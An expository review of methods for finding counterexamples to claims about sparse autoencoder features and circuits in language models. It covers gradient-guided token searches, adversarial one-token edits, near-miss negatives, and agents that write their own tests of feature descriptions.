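Researchers who choose inputs by category must guess correctly which category will contain inputs that refute the claimed mechanism, but a guided search doesn't require this guess. The search starts from any text, estimates which changes would raise a chosen score most, tries them and keeps the best. So far researchers have mainly used such searches on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although the same method could test a claim about a circuit.

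### How to search over words

A search over images can follow the gradient directly, because slightly changing a pixel's brightness still gives a valid image. Text is made of discrete tokens, so moving the embedding of "basketball" slightly in a useful direction gives a vector that matches no token. Rounding that vector to the nearest real token can lose the effect of the move, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models*.

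The usual solution is an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Write the token at position $i$ as a vector $e_i$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the current token $a$. If $f$ is the score to raise, replacing $a$ with another token $b$ changes it by roughly

$$f(x_{i\to b}) - f(x) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}[b] - \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}[a]$$

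A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position. For the 15 tokens of the Tiffany sentence and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that covers some 750,000 swaps. The estimates are crude, because a gradient describes small steps and a swap is a long jump. The algorithm therefore has to try the promising swaps:

1. It computes the gradient and shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position.
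2. It makes a batch of candidate texts, each with one swap drawn at random from the shortlists.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and measures the actual value of $f$.
4. It keeps the best candidate and starts again from there.

Without a penalty for unnatural text, this procedure ends up producing gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximise $f(x) - \lambda H(x)$, where $H(x)$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in $x$, and $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. $H$ is high when the text is unpredictable. They run the search with eight values of $\lambda$ at once, so that a researcher can choose afterwards how natural the text has to be. With their settings, one search tests about 77,000 candidate texts and takes around 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

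Their tests on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, included a neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e.". Using the search, they found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and responds even more strongly when a text combines several such phrases, which ordinary text rarely does. But 60 searches on this neuron from different random starting texts ended with maximum activations between 2.4 and 10.2, and many got stuck where no single swap helped. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that no counterexample exists.

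Searching isn't always better than sampling, either. Thompson and colleagues also looked for texts that push the model's internal state in a random direction. The search easily beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text when they set no limit on $H$, but the scan did slightly better when they required reasonably natural text.

### The same search against a circuit

To attack a circuit, a tester would replace $f$ with the divergence between the full network $M$ and the circuit $C$:

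$$\max_{x \in S}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

The rest of the loop stays the same. Each step runs the network and the circuit on $x$, with $\tilde{x}$ as the patch input, and takes the gradient through both runs. The tester can also search over $\tilde{x}$ if the claim covers every patch input. If the claim is only about the average over patch inputs, $f$ should be the divergence averaged over many of them.

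The difficult part is keeping $x$ inside the scope $S$. For IOI, the tester could fix the template's wording and let the search change only the names, the place and the object. The giver's name has to occur twice, so the search has to change both mentions together. Changing only the second "Sean" in the Tiffany sentence, for example, would leave three different people and no repeated name.

A tester could try every word in the object slot, since GPT-2 small is fast and its vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. The gradient becomes useful when several slots vary at once, because a hundred names for each person, a thousand places and a thousand objects already make ten billion sentences. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that the circuit might do very badly on objects outside the standard dataset's eight, and asked what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give an atomic bomb.

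No published study appears to have run this search against a circuit in a language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closest, but its method is designed to prove that no input in a small region exceeds the tolerance, not to find one that does. The sampled IOI failures therefore give only a lower bound on the circuit's worst-case error, and an optimizer that started from the ten worst sentences could probably find worse ones with little compute.

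### Concept overlap

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) present the main optimized attack on SAEs in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They first published the study in May 2025 as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* and revised it in January 2026.

They start from the idea that an SAE should give similar features to texts with similar meanings and different features to texts with different meanings. It can fail in two ways, and each gives the search an objective. Let $d_x$ be the number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and let $d_z$ measure how different their active features are. Then the search looks for

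$$\max_{x'}\, d_z(x, x') \ \text{ with } d_x(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad \min_{x'}\, d_z(x, x') \ \text{ with } d_x(x,x') \ge \delta$$

The first objective finds similar inputs with unlike features, and the second finds unlike inputs with similar features.

Li and colleagues define $d_z$ as 1 minus the concept overlap, which is the share of the $k$ most active features that two texts have in common. Suppose $k$ is 20 and 5 of the most active features on a business headline are also among the most active on a sports headline. The overlap is then 0.25. If a change to the business headline raises the number of shared features to 10, the overlap rises to 0.50.

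An untargeted attack changes a text to reduce its overlap with the original as much as possible. A targeted attack takes a text and an unrelated target, such as the two headlines, and edits the text to raise its overlap with the target. One edit can bring the texts at most one token closer, so they remain unrelated on the surface.

Both kinds of attack can also target a single feature, with the goal of switching it on or off. This makes four settings, and the two single-feature settings each have an "on" and an "off" form.

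Concept overlap is a count, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Li and colleagues instead compute gradients from the cosine similarity between the encoder's raw scores on the two texts, which is smoother, and then choose among the candidates by the overlap itself. For a single feature, they choose candidates by that feature's rank among all features. They shortlist 300 tokens at each position and try 100 or 200 candidates per round for 10 to 30 rounds.

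Each attack in the revised study may change or add only one token. For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues run $n+1$ attacks, one on each token and one that adds a token at the end, and report the average result. They also append the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text and read the features at the last of these words, where the model's activations should reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. The results therefore concern the features at one position after one particular prompt.

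### One changed token

Li and colleagues tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using SAEs with 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts were short instructions, news headlines, snippets of film reviews and sentences about the arts. For each combination of model, SAE and type of text, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs whose overlap was below 0.30, or below 0.35 for the smaller Gemma.

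Changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated target and, in the untargeted attacks, cut the overlap with the original to between 20 and 30 percent. Targeted attacks could switch more than 60 percent of the chosen features, and about 90 percent when the aim was to turn a feature off. These figures are for the larger Gemma model on the instructions, and other combinations of model and data showed similar trends. The attacks also worked at other depths in the models, though targeted attacks reached lower overlaps in later layers.

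The examples below are among the successes that Li and colleagues list. A lower rank means a more active feature.

| Text | Swap | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Federated sales decline in August" | sales → defenses | overlap with a headline about a runner | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | Depot → UITableView | overlap with the original | 100% | 23.8% |
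| "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" | bounce → estate | rank of one feature | 9,715 | 9 |
| "Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent" | Percent → Explanation | rank of one feature | 8 | 3,006 |
| A sculptor invites viewers "to reconsider form and fluidity" | reconsider → IBarButtonItem | overlap with an unrelated text | 28.0% | 54.5% |
| "aesthetics meets ethics at the door" | ethics → Hypothesis | overlap with the original | 100% | 17.6% |

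The overlap doesn't nearly double in every case. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper reports replacements and added suffixes separately. On the arts texts, replacing one token raised the overlap with the target by 29 percent in Llama and 32 percent in Gemma, while adding a suffix of up to three tokens raised it by 75 percent in Llama and 69 percent in Gemma. These must be relative changes, since the overlap started at about 31 percent and can't exceed 100. Replacing one token therefore brought it to about 41 percent, and adding a suffix brought it to about 54 percent. The arts texts are the longest in the study, so a single token probably has less effect in them.

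The attacks failed completely in one setting, when Li and colleagues tried to activate the features that were least active on a text, without a target. They suspect that these features are dead, meaning that no input activates them. If so, the failure is not evidence that features that do activate are stable, because dead features don't affect any interpretation.

Strongly active features were also sometimes hard to switch off. In the first version, untargeted attacks on the most active features in an arts text switched off only 23 to 34 percent of them. Targeted attacks succeeded more often, partly because Li and colleagues chose features that were active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other, so every feature was known to switch under some input.

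### Did the SAE fail, or did the text change?

A change in the features is an error only if the network's own representation of what those features describe stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks barely affect the model, and they offer two checks on the models themselves.

For the main one, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from the network's activations. The properties were whether an instruction is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a review is positive and whether a sentence is about the arts. The probes were right on at least 90 percent of the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it didn't rise in four of the twelve combinations.

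The first version used a different check, in which a second language model compared the original model's summaries of the unaltered and altered texts. The second model found no notable difference for 93 to 100 percent of the successful attacks.

Both checks are coarse. "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" is still recognisably a business headline, so the probe should classify it as one. But it no longer names Office Depot, so a feature for office-supply shops should stop activating. Similarly, a summary may omit a stray piece of code that has considerably changed the model's activations.

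In fact the features can't change unless the activations do, because the SAE computes them from nothing else. If the activation vector $h$ moves by $\Delta h$, the raw score of a feature with encoder weights $w$ changes by $w \cdot \Delta h$, and therefore

$$|\Delta \text{score}| \le \|w\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

In the Gemma SAEs, each feature has a fixed threshold. A feature whose score is above its threshold by a margin $m$ can switch off only if $h$ moves by at least $m/\|w\|$. A barely active feature may therefore switch off after a tiny movement, while a strongly active one requires a substantial change in the network's activations. Reporting the size of $\Delta h$ and how well the SAE reconstructs the new $h$ would make it much easier to tell whether the SAE is at fault. A second probe, trained on the SAE features, would also help. If it classified business headlines as sports and the probe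 trained on the activations did not, the SAE would clearly have lost information that the network kept.

Some of the attacks change what the text is about. Replacing Federated's "sales" with "defenses" changes the headline's meaning, and the new headline may well have more in common with one about sport. In another example from the first version, the original sentence is about Islamic architecture and the target is about autonomous vehicles. The search appended "UAV AMC algorithms". A UAV is a drone, so any feature for autonomous vehicles that this activated would have activated correctly.

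The attacks also transfer between models, so a text altered to change one model's features has a weaker but still clear effect on another's. Li and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the SAEs are fragile. It could also be evidence against fragility, because the SAEs were trained separately for each model, and a change that affects all of them may reflect a real change in the text.

All this assumes that edit distance tracks meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the distance in meaning between two texts lies between $L_1 d_x$ and $L_2 d_x$, where $d_x$ is the edit distance and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. A perfect paraphrase in different words breaks the lower limit, because its edit distance is large and its distance in meaning is zero. The upper limit is too loose, because adding "not" to "the shares rose" takes only an edit or two and reverses the claim. Two texts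 separated by a small edit distance have similar wording, but a correct set of features could still differ between them.

### Ordinary synonyms

As a comparison, Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. These versions kept 66 to 73 percent of the original's top features, depending on the model and SAE. None of the chosen individual features switched on or off.

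The top features shift by about 30 percent even under harmless rewording, so an attack that leaves an overlap of 25 percent should be compared with a baseline of about 70 percent rather than 100. The gap is still large. A targeted attack even brings a text's overlap with an unrelated target to within about 15 points of the overlap between a text and a version of itself with a synonym swapped in. But neither check shows what a random word would do. If "Office banana Sees Profit Below Views" also lost most of its features, the result would mainly show the effect of nonsense words rather than a carefully chosen weakness.

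Concept overlap may also exaggerate how much an interpretation changes, because it treats two features as entirely different even if both respond to, say, company earnings. SAEs often split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature activates in place of a general one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. Wider SAEs can split concepts among more features, and in both Gemma models the wider SAE kept slightly fewer features under synonym swaps.

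Lamsiyah and colleagues also argue that a test must hold constant whatever the claim says should not change. A feature for the past tense should stay active when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for the word "sales" need not stay active when that word is removed. Concept overlap does not distinguish between these cases.

One of Li and colleagues' smaller experiments avoids several of these problems. They took features with clear published labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and attacked them in the texts that activate them most, without the added prompt. One feature responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man hurling a radio at a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" near the start switched the feature off at the unchanged word "hurled". This is a plausible counterexample to the claim that the feature detects such words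 in any context. Li and colleagues show only a few such successes, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

### An average of attacks is not a worst case

These objections suggest that the study overstates the SAEs' errors, but its averages understate how far the features can move. If nine of the ten attacks on a nine-token headline cut the overlap to 0.30 and the tenth cuts it to 0.05, the study's average is still 0.275.

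The success rates for single features have the same problem. A feature that flips in six of the ten attacks counts as 60 percent, although one flip is enough to refute a claim that no one-token change can flip it. An average success rate of 60 percent means at least 60 percent of the tested features flipped somewhere in the text, and the true share is probably much higher.

The search is also incomplete. Li and colleagues used a single GPU and expect that more memory or more rounds would produce stronger attacks. If only one token can change, a tester with enough computing time could find the exact worst case by trying every token in the vocabulary at every position.

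### Keeping the text natural

Most claims about features arguably don't cover inputs like program code in the middle of a headline. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied the fluency-penalised search of Thompson and colleagues to 205 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, to find fluent text that activates a feature as strongly as possible. They chose features that vary in how often they fire, how many different words trigger them and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage.

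For 95 percent of the features, the search found text that activated the feature more strongly than the best examples in a large body of ordinary text. GPT-4o, given the feature's description and those examples, did so for only 17 percent. Two refinements do slightly better than the basic search on most features. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidates. The other freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and has a different model fill in the rest, so the search can change several words at once and keep improving when no single swap helps.

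However, Graham and colleagues set a loose limit on fluency, accepting texts with a cross-entropy $H$ of up to 9. Thompson and colleagues found an average of 3.7 for ordinary 12-token passages and treated anything below 6 as reasonably normal. One of their results, with an $H of about 8.8, contains the string "canine not running" followed by punctuation from program code. The two studies may have measured $H$ with different models, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but a limit of 9 probably allows a good deal of text that nobody would write.

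A text that produces a record activation is a counterexample only if the feature's description doesn't fit it, which was the case for some of the features Graham and colleagues examined. Thompson and colleagues warn that the most extreme text their own method finds may be unrepresentative of what a feature usually responds to.

### Why features drop out, and whether training helps

Two studies from September 2026 found similar instability without gradient-guided token swaps. Ladner and Althoff saw many of the top features change when they substituted synonyms or paraphrased the input, in both SAEs and transcoders across five model families. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a cause in one common type of SAE, which keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. The lowest-scoring of those $k$ features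 can be set to zero because another feature overtakes it, even if its own score hardly changes.

Huang and colleagues measured each feature's sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs of three widths on GPT-2 with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128. For rare features, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while width made almost no difference. Raising $k$ also made the SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, so ranking them by reconstruction accuracy, the usual test, would have favoured the SAEs whose rare features were less sensitive.

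A feature's margin above the cutoff predicted whether it would drop out. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 percent of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6 percent. In one case, a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th, the last rank the SAE kept, to 155th.

Small crossings like this could explain much of what Li and colleagues saw with synonyms, but not the fall from 8th place to 3,006th for the headline about Philippine shares. So the optimized attacks must do more than push weak features across a cutoff.

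Huang and colleagues then tried to train the problem away. They added a penalty that applies when a feature active on a text scores too low on its paraphrase:

$$\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

Here $a_i(x')$ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is the target margin. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and the reconstruction error barely changed. A simpler remedy, widening the gap at the cutoff for every input, quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity.

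Most of the improvement came from features staying active more often in general. The share of active features that survived a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. The share that stayed active on an unrelated text must therefore have risen too, from about 0.45 to 0.51. High sensitivity alone doesn't make an SAE useful for interpretation, because features that were always active would have perfect sensitivity without distinguishing one text from another.

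The method also helped less in other models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in a small Qwen model and barely changed in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639. Far fewer inputs have a crowded cutoff in Gemma, so the penalty had less to correct.

Huang and colleagues trained and tested their SAEs on paraphrases, so it is unclear how the SAEs would perform on optimized inputs. Ladner and Althoff trained an SAE for GPT-2 on adversarial inputs. Its reconstructions stayed much closer to the network's activations, but its top features were hardly more stable, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is so sensitive to changes in wording.

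## Finding counterexamples to a feature's written description

A description such as "legal disputes" predicts that a feature is active on texts about legal disputes and inactive on all others. The description fails if the feature is inactive on a report about a lawsuit or active on a recipe. A one-token change that switches the feature off refutes the description only if the description predicted that the feature would stay active.

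Suppose a tester runs 10,000 passages through the model and counts the outcomes.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| About a legal dispute | 60 | 40 |
| About something else | 20 | 9,880 |

Two ratios measure the two kinds of failure:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \Pr(\text{active}\mid\text{fits}) = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \Pr(\text{fits}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{60}{80} = 75\%$$

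Sensitivity is low when the feature misses texts that the description covers, and precision is low when the feature responds to texts it doesn't cover. Some papers treat the description as a detector of the feature's activity, so they call the first measure precision and the second recall.

The description is correct for 99.4 percent of the passages, but a claim that the feature is never active would be correct for 99.2 percent, so overall accuracy is not informative here. If the description is read as a universal claim, it has 60 counterexamples.

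### Random negatives and near misses

In the standard test, which Paulo and colleagues helped to establish, a scorer model reads the description and judges which passages activate the feature. Typically, half of the passages activate it and the other half are a random sample of those that don't. In the example, only 40 of the 9,920 passages that don't activate the feature are about legal disputes. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of them in fewer than one test in five, so the test usually misses low sensitivity.

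This favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose the other 20 activating passages are about new legislation, and 400 of the silent passages concern law, including the 40 about disputes. The description "law" then fits every activating passage. If the scorer always judges correctly whether a passage fits a description, the two descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Sensitivity | Precision | Score with random negatives | Score with negatives about law |
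|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal disputes" | 60% | 75% | 87% | 82.5% |
| "law" | 17% | 100% | 98% | 50% |

The description "law" looks nearly perfect when tested against random negatives, even though the feature doesn't activate on five out of six passages about law. The description does no better than guessing when the negatives are near misses, which here are passages about law that don't activate the feature.

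Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, introduced an automatic search for near misses, sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it. They report that near misses refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad. Because many features respond to more than one thing, they also replace the usual single phrase with a description made of separate components, and refine it over several rounds with a tree-based procedure. Both changes improved the descriptions. But each added component adds predictions to test and needs its own near misses.

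Negative examples can also be texts that activate a similar feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two models and found only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. McCann proposes giving a judge the description of one feature and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If the description fits both texts equally well, the judge can only guess which text activates the described feature. The proposal is untested and would need about 32 times as many judgments as the standard test.

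Shared labels also provide counterexamples. If "plural nouns" exactly described all 101 features with that label, they would all be active on the same words, so any text that activates one but not another contradicts at least one of the labels. The experts knew the labels were incomplete, and their notes restrict some of them to algebra or scientific writing.

A scorer may even be able to recognize the negatives without using the description. In a variant of the test called fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks show where the feature is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 such tests stored on Neuronpedia. In the activating passages, the token with the strongest activation was always in the centre and marked, whereas the negatives almost never had a mark in that position. A rule that used only the marks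 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the description. The models evidently didn't fully use this shortcut, but a high score on this data doesn't require a good description.

### Partly random autoencoders

If the standard test can give high scores to poor descriptions, it may also give them to poor features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In the main restricted version, each feature's decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that initial direction. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained normally.

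GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE, and a second copy used the descriptions to distinguish 50 activating texts from 50 random non-activating texts for each feature. The average score was 0.87 for the restricted SAEs, whose features had to stay close to random directions, and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. Guessing would score 0.5, so the restricted SAEs' improvement over chance was more than 90% of the ordinary SAEs' improvement.

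The restricted features were less random than this may suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activations, nearly every useful direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so the decoder could still learn useful directions. Another version, which fixed the encoder's directions at random, is a stricter comparison for descriptions. It did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7.

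The descriptions of the restricted features may well be accurate, because a trained encoder can pick out a recognisable kind of text whatever the decoder does. The natural test measures whether a description separates a feature's activating texts from random ones. A high score doesn't show that the SAE has found units the network uses, and because the comparison texts are random, it doesn't show that the description is specific either. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs themselves, and suggest that new SAEs should have to beat these baselines.

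### Features that supposedly detect reasoning

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and several studies have identified SAE features that supposedly represent this reasoning. They select features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also share words such as "Wait", "Let" and "Therefore", so this method would select a feature that detects only those words.

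Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (the ICML 2026 version is titled *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*). They require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to ignore phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and to stay active when a paraphrase preserves the logic. Their test has three steps.

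1. They measured each feature's highest activation on 1,000 worked solutions and 1,000 texts from a general collection, all cut to 64 tokens. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They did this with two sets of solutions, one to mathematics problems and one to general questions.
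2. They found the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly in the solutions and inserted a few of them into the general texts. A feature counted as responding if its average activation rose by a statistically significant 0.2 standard deviations or more under any of several ways of inserting them.
3. For up to 20 of the remaining features in each setting, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detects and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern, and others were paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest original reasoning sample. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature less than a twentieth as strongly as that sample. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three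 counterexamples of each kind.

The following counts for the three main models sum the results over layers and both sets of solutions, so a feature selected in both sets counts twice.

| Model | Selected | Responded to inserted tokens | Did not respond | Tested with written counterexamples | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 600 | 402 | 198 | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 600 | 498 | 102 | 91 | 0 |
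| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 136 | 64 | 40 | 0 |

Of the 1,036 features that responded to the tokens, 614 had a rise in activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a large effect. The study counts the best result from several attempts and compares it with unaltered text, so an effect that any out-of-place word would produce also counts. The standard deviation measures how much activations vary among the general texts, so even a large rise may leave a feature far below its activation on real reasoning.

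The written counterexamples are better evidence, because their thresholds depend on how active the feature was on reasoning. For example, one text without reasoning begins with "Okay" and is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

None of the 248 features passed, but a feature that is right about nine texts in ten could still fail, because Gemini has to find only a few counterexamples in each direction. Gemini also made the final classification. The result refutes the claim that any of these features is active on reasoning and nothing else. It doesn't measure their sensitivity or precision, so some may still be useful but imperfect indicators. Ma and colleagues add that the models may represent reasoning across many features, which tests of single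 features can't rule out.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that track wording. Suppose that the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of length about 1, spread over $k-1$ other directions, that varies with how the reasoning is expressed. In an idealized SAE with one feature per direction and a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best choice is to subtract $\lambda/2$ from the size of each component and set anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of $a-\lambda/2$. The components of $b\,g$ have a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so most of them disappear if $k$ is large.

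For example, if $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.9. If the rest is spread over 1,000 directions, the theorem implies that less than 0.2 percent of its expected squared length survives. The model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so it explains how an SAE could miss reasoning but doesn't show that SAEs do so in practice.

In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the selected features in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 or 33.3 percent, depending on the feature, though they describe the effects as minimal. Amplifying at least two of the features therefore changed the model's answers considerably, even though "reasoning" describes those features poorly.

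### Sensitivity without a description

When a feature fails to activate on text that fits its description, the description may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two explanations by leaving out the description. They give GPT-4.1 mini a set of 15 passages that activate a feature, ask for ten new passages of the same kind, and count how many activate it. If the original passages are all about watermelons, the new ones might include a sorbet recipe and a sentence about craving watermelon. In early trials, adding a written description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

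They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Because each feature was tested on only ten passages, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15 percent of the time, but almost never 0.2 or less.

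Flaws in the passages probably don't explain why some failed to activate the feature. Annotators who did not know where each passage came from rated 79 percent of those passages as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it. A feature may still follow a narrower rule that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. When an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training it to keep few features active can stop the mathematics feature from activating on texts about algebra. This may partly explain why average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000.

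These averages are fairly high, but they exclude many features. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these made up 79 percent of the sample from the widest SAEs. The exclusions may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features, while Huang and colleagues found that allowing more active features lowered sensitivity to paraphrases. The drop that Huang and colleagues measured was in rare features, which Tian and colleagues had left out.

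### Agents that write their own tests

Language models can also test a description on new texts they write, then revise it. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four descriptions of a feature from the ten examples that activate it most strongly and writes a text to test each one. Given the feature's activity on that text, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tries another text.

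They compared the results with Neuronpedia's descriptions for about 120 features from three models. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new texts written from a description activate the feature, so it is close to sensitivity. Predictive accuracy measures how well a description predicts activations on existing text, as in a natural test. The scores below are averages over the twelve layers they tested.

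| Descriptions | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SAGE | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Text generated from Neuronpedia's descriptions often failed to activate the feature, and the natural test barely showed this. The larger improvement in generative accuracy is partly expected, because SAGE revises its descriptions using much the same kind of test.

Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting negative contractions with "n't", but the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and SAGE narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in program code but not to a sentence about locking a door. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which texts written to match the description "third-person singular verbs" failed to activate a feature that turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

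*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests each description by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent then scores the description on seven measures and revises it up to four times. A revised description scored best for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on which model wrote it.

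The revisions' win rate is weak evidence of improvement because the original description competes against as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would win 80 percent of the time. Each description also has its own set of test texts, so it may win because its texts are easier. The individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, and the revisions identified the informal French it had missed.

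Writing texts that fit a description is a good way to find features that stay silent when the description predicts they will activate, but finding activations that the description doesn't predict requires testing texts that don't fit it. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and record which ones activate the feature. This finds all single-token triggers in that template but misses features that need a longer context. The gradient-guided searches that Li and colleagues used may be better suited to those features.

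Cost limits how widely researchers can use these agents. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. An agent has to call a model many times for each feature, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested only 60 features with their most capable one.

### A wrong description or a faulty feature

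Someone defending a feature can answer any of these counterexamples by blaming the description. The "can't" feature, for example, may be perfectly reliable even though the claim that it detects all negative contractions was wrong. Many of the features that failed as reasoning detectors may likewise be good detectors of phrases such as "Let's break down".

Revising the description can help show whether the description or the feature is at fault. The tester rewrites the description to account for the counterexamples, then looks for new texts that fit it but don't activate the feature, and for new texts that activate the feature but don't fit. The texts have to be new because any description can be made to fit a fixed list of failures by adding exceptions. If the revised description holds up, the old one was at fault. If revisions keep failing, the problem is more likely to be the feature, although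 the tester may not have found the right description. In one case, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent found several unrelated descriptions that did about equally well, including one about code and equations and another about medical research, and reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to judge whether descriptions fail because they miss a feature's pattern or because the feature has no coherent pattern. Each expert labelled about 100 features by hand, using examples of what activated each feature and three model-written descriptions of it. A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. According to these labels, 45 to 51 percent of the features had good descriptions, 43 to 46 percent had no coherent pattern to describe, and only 5 to 9 percent had a pattern that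 the descriptions missed.

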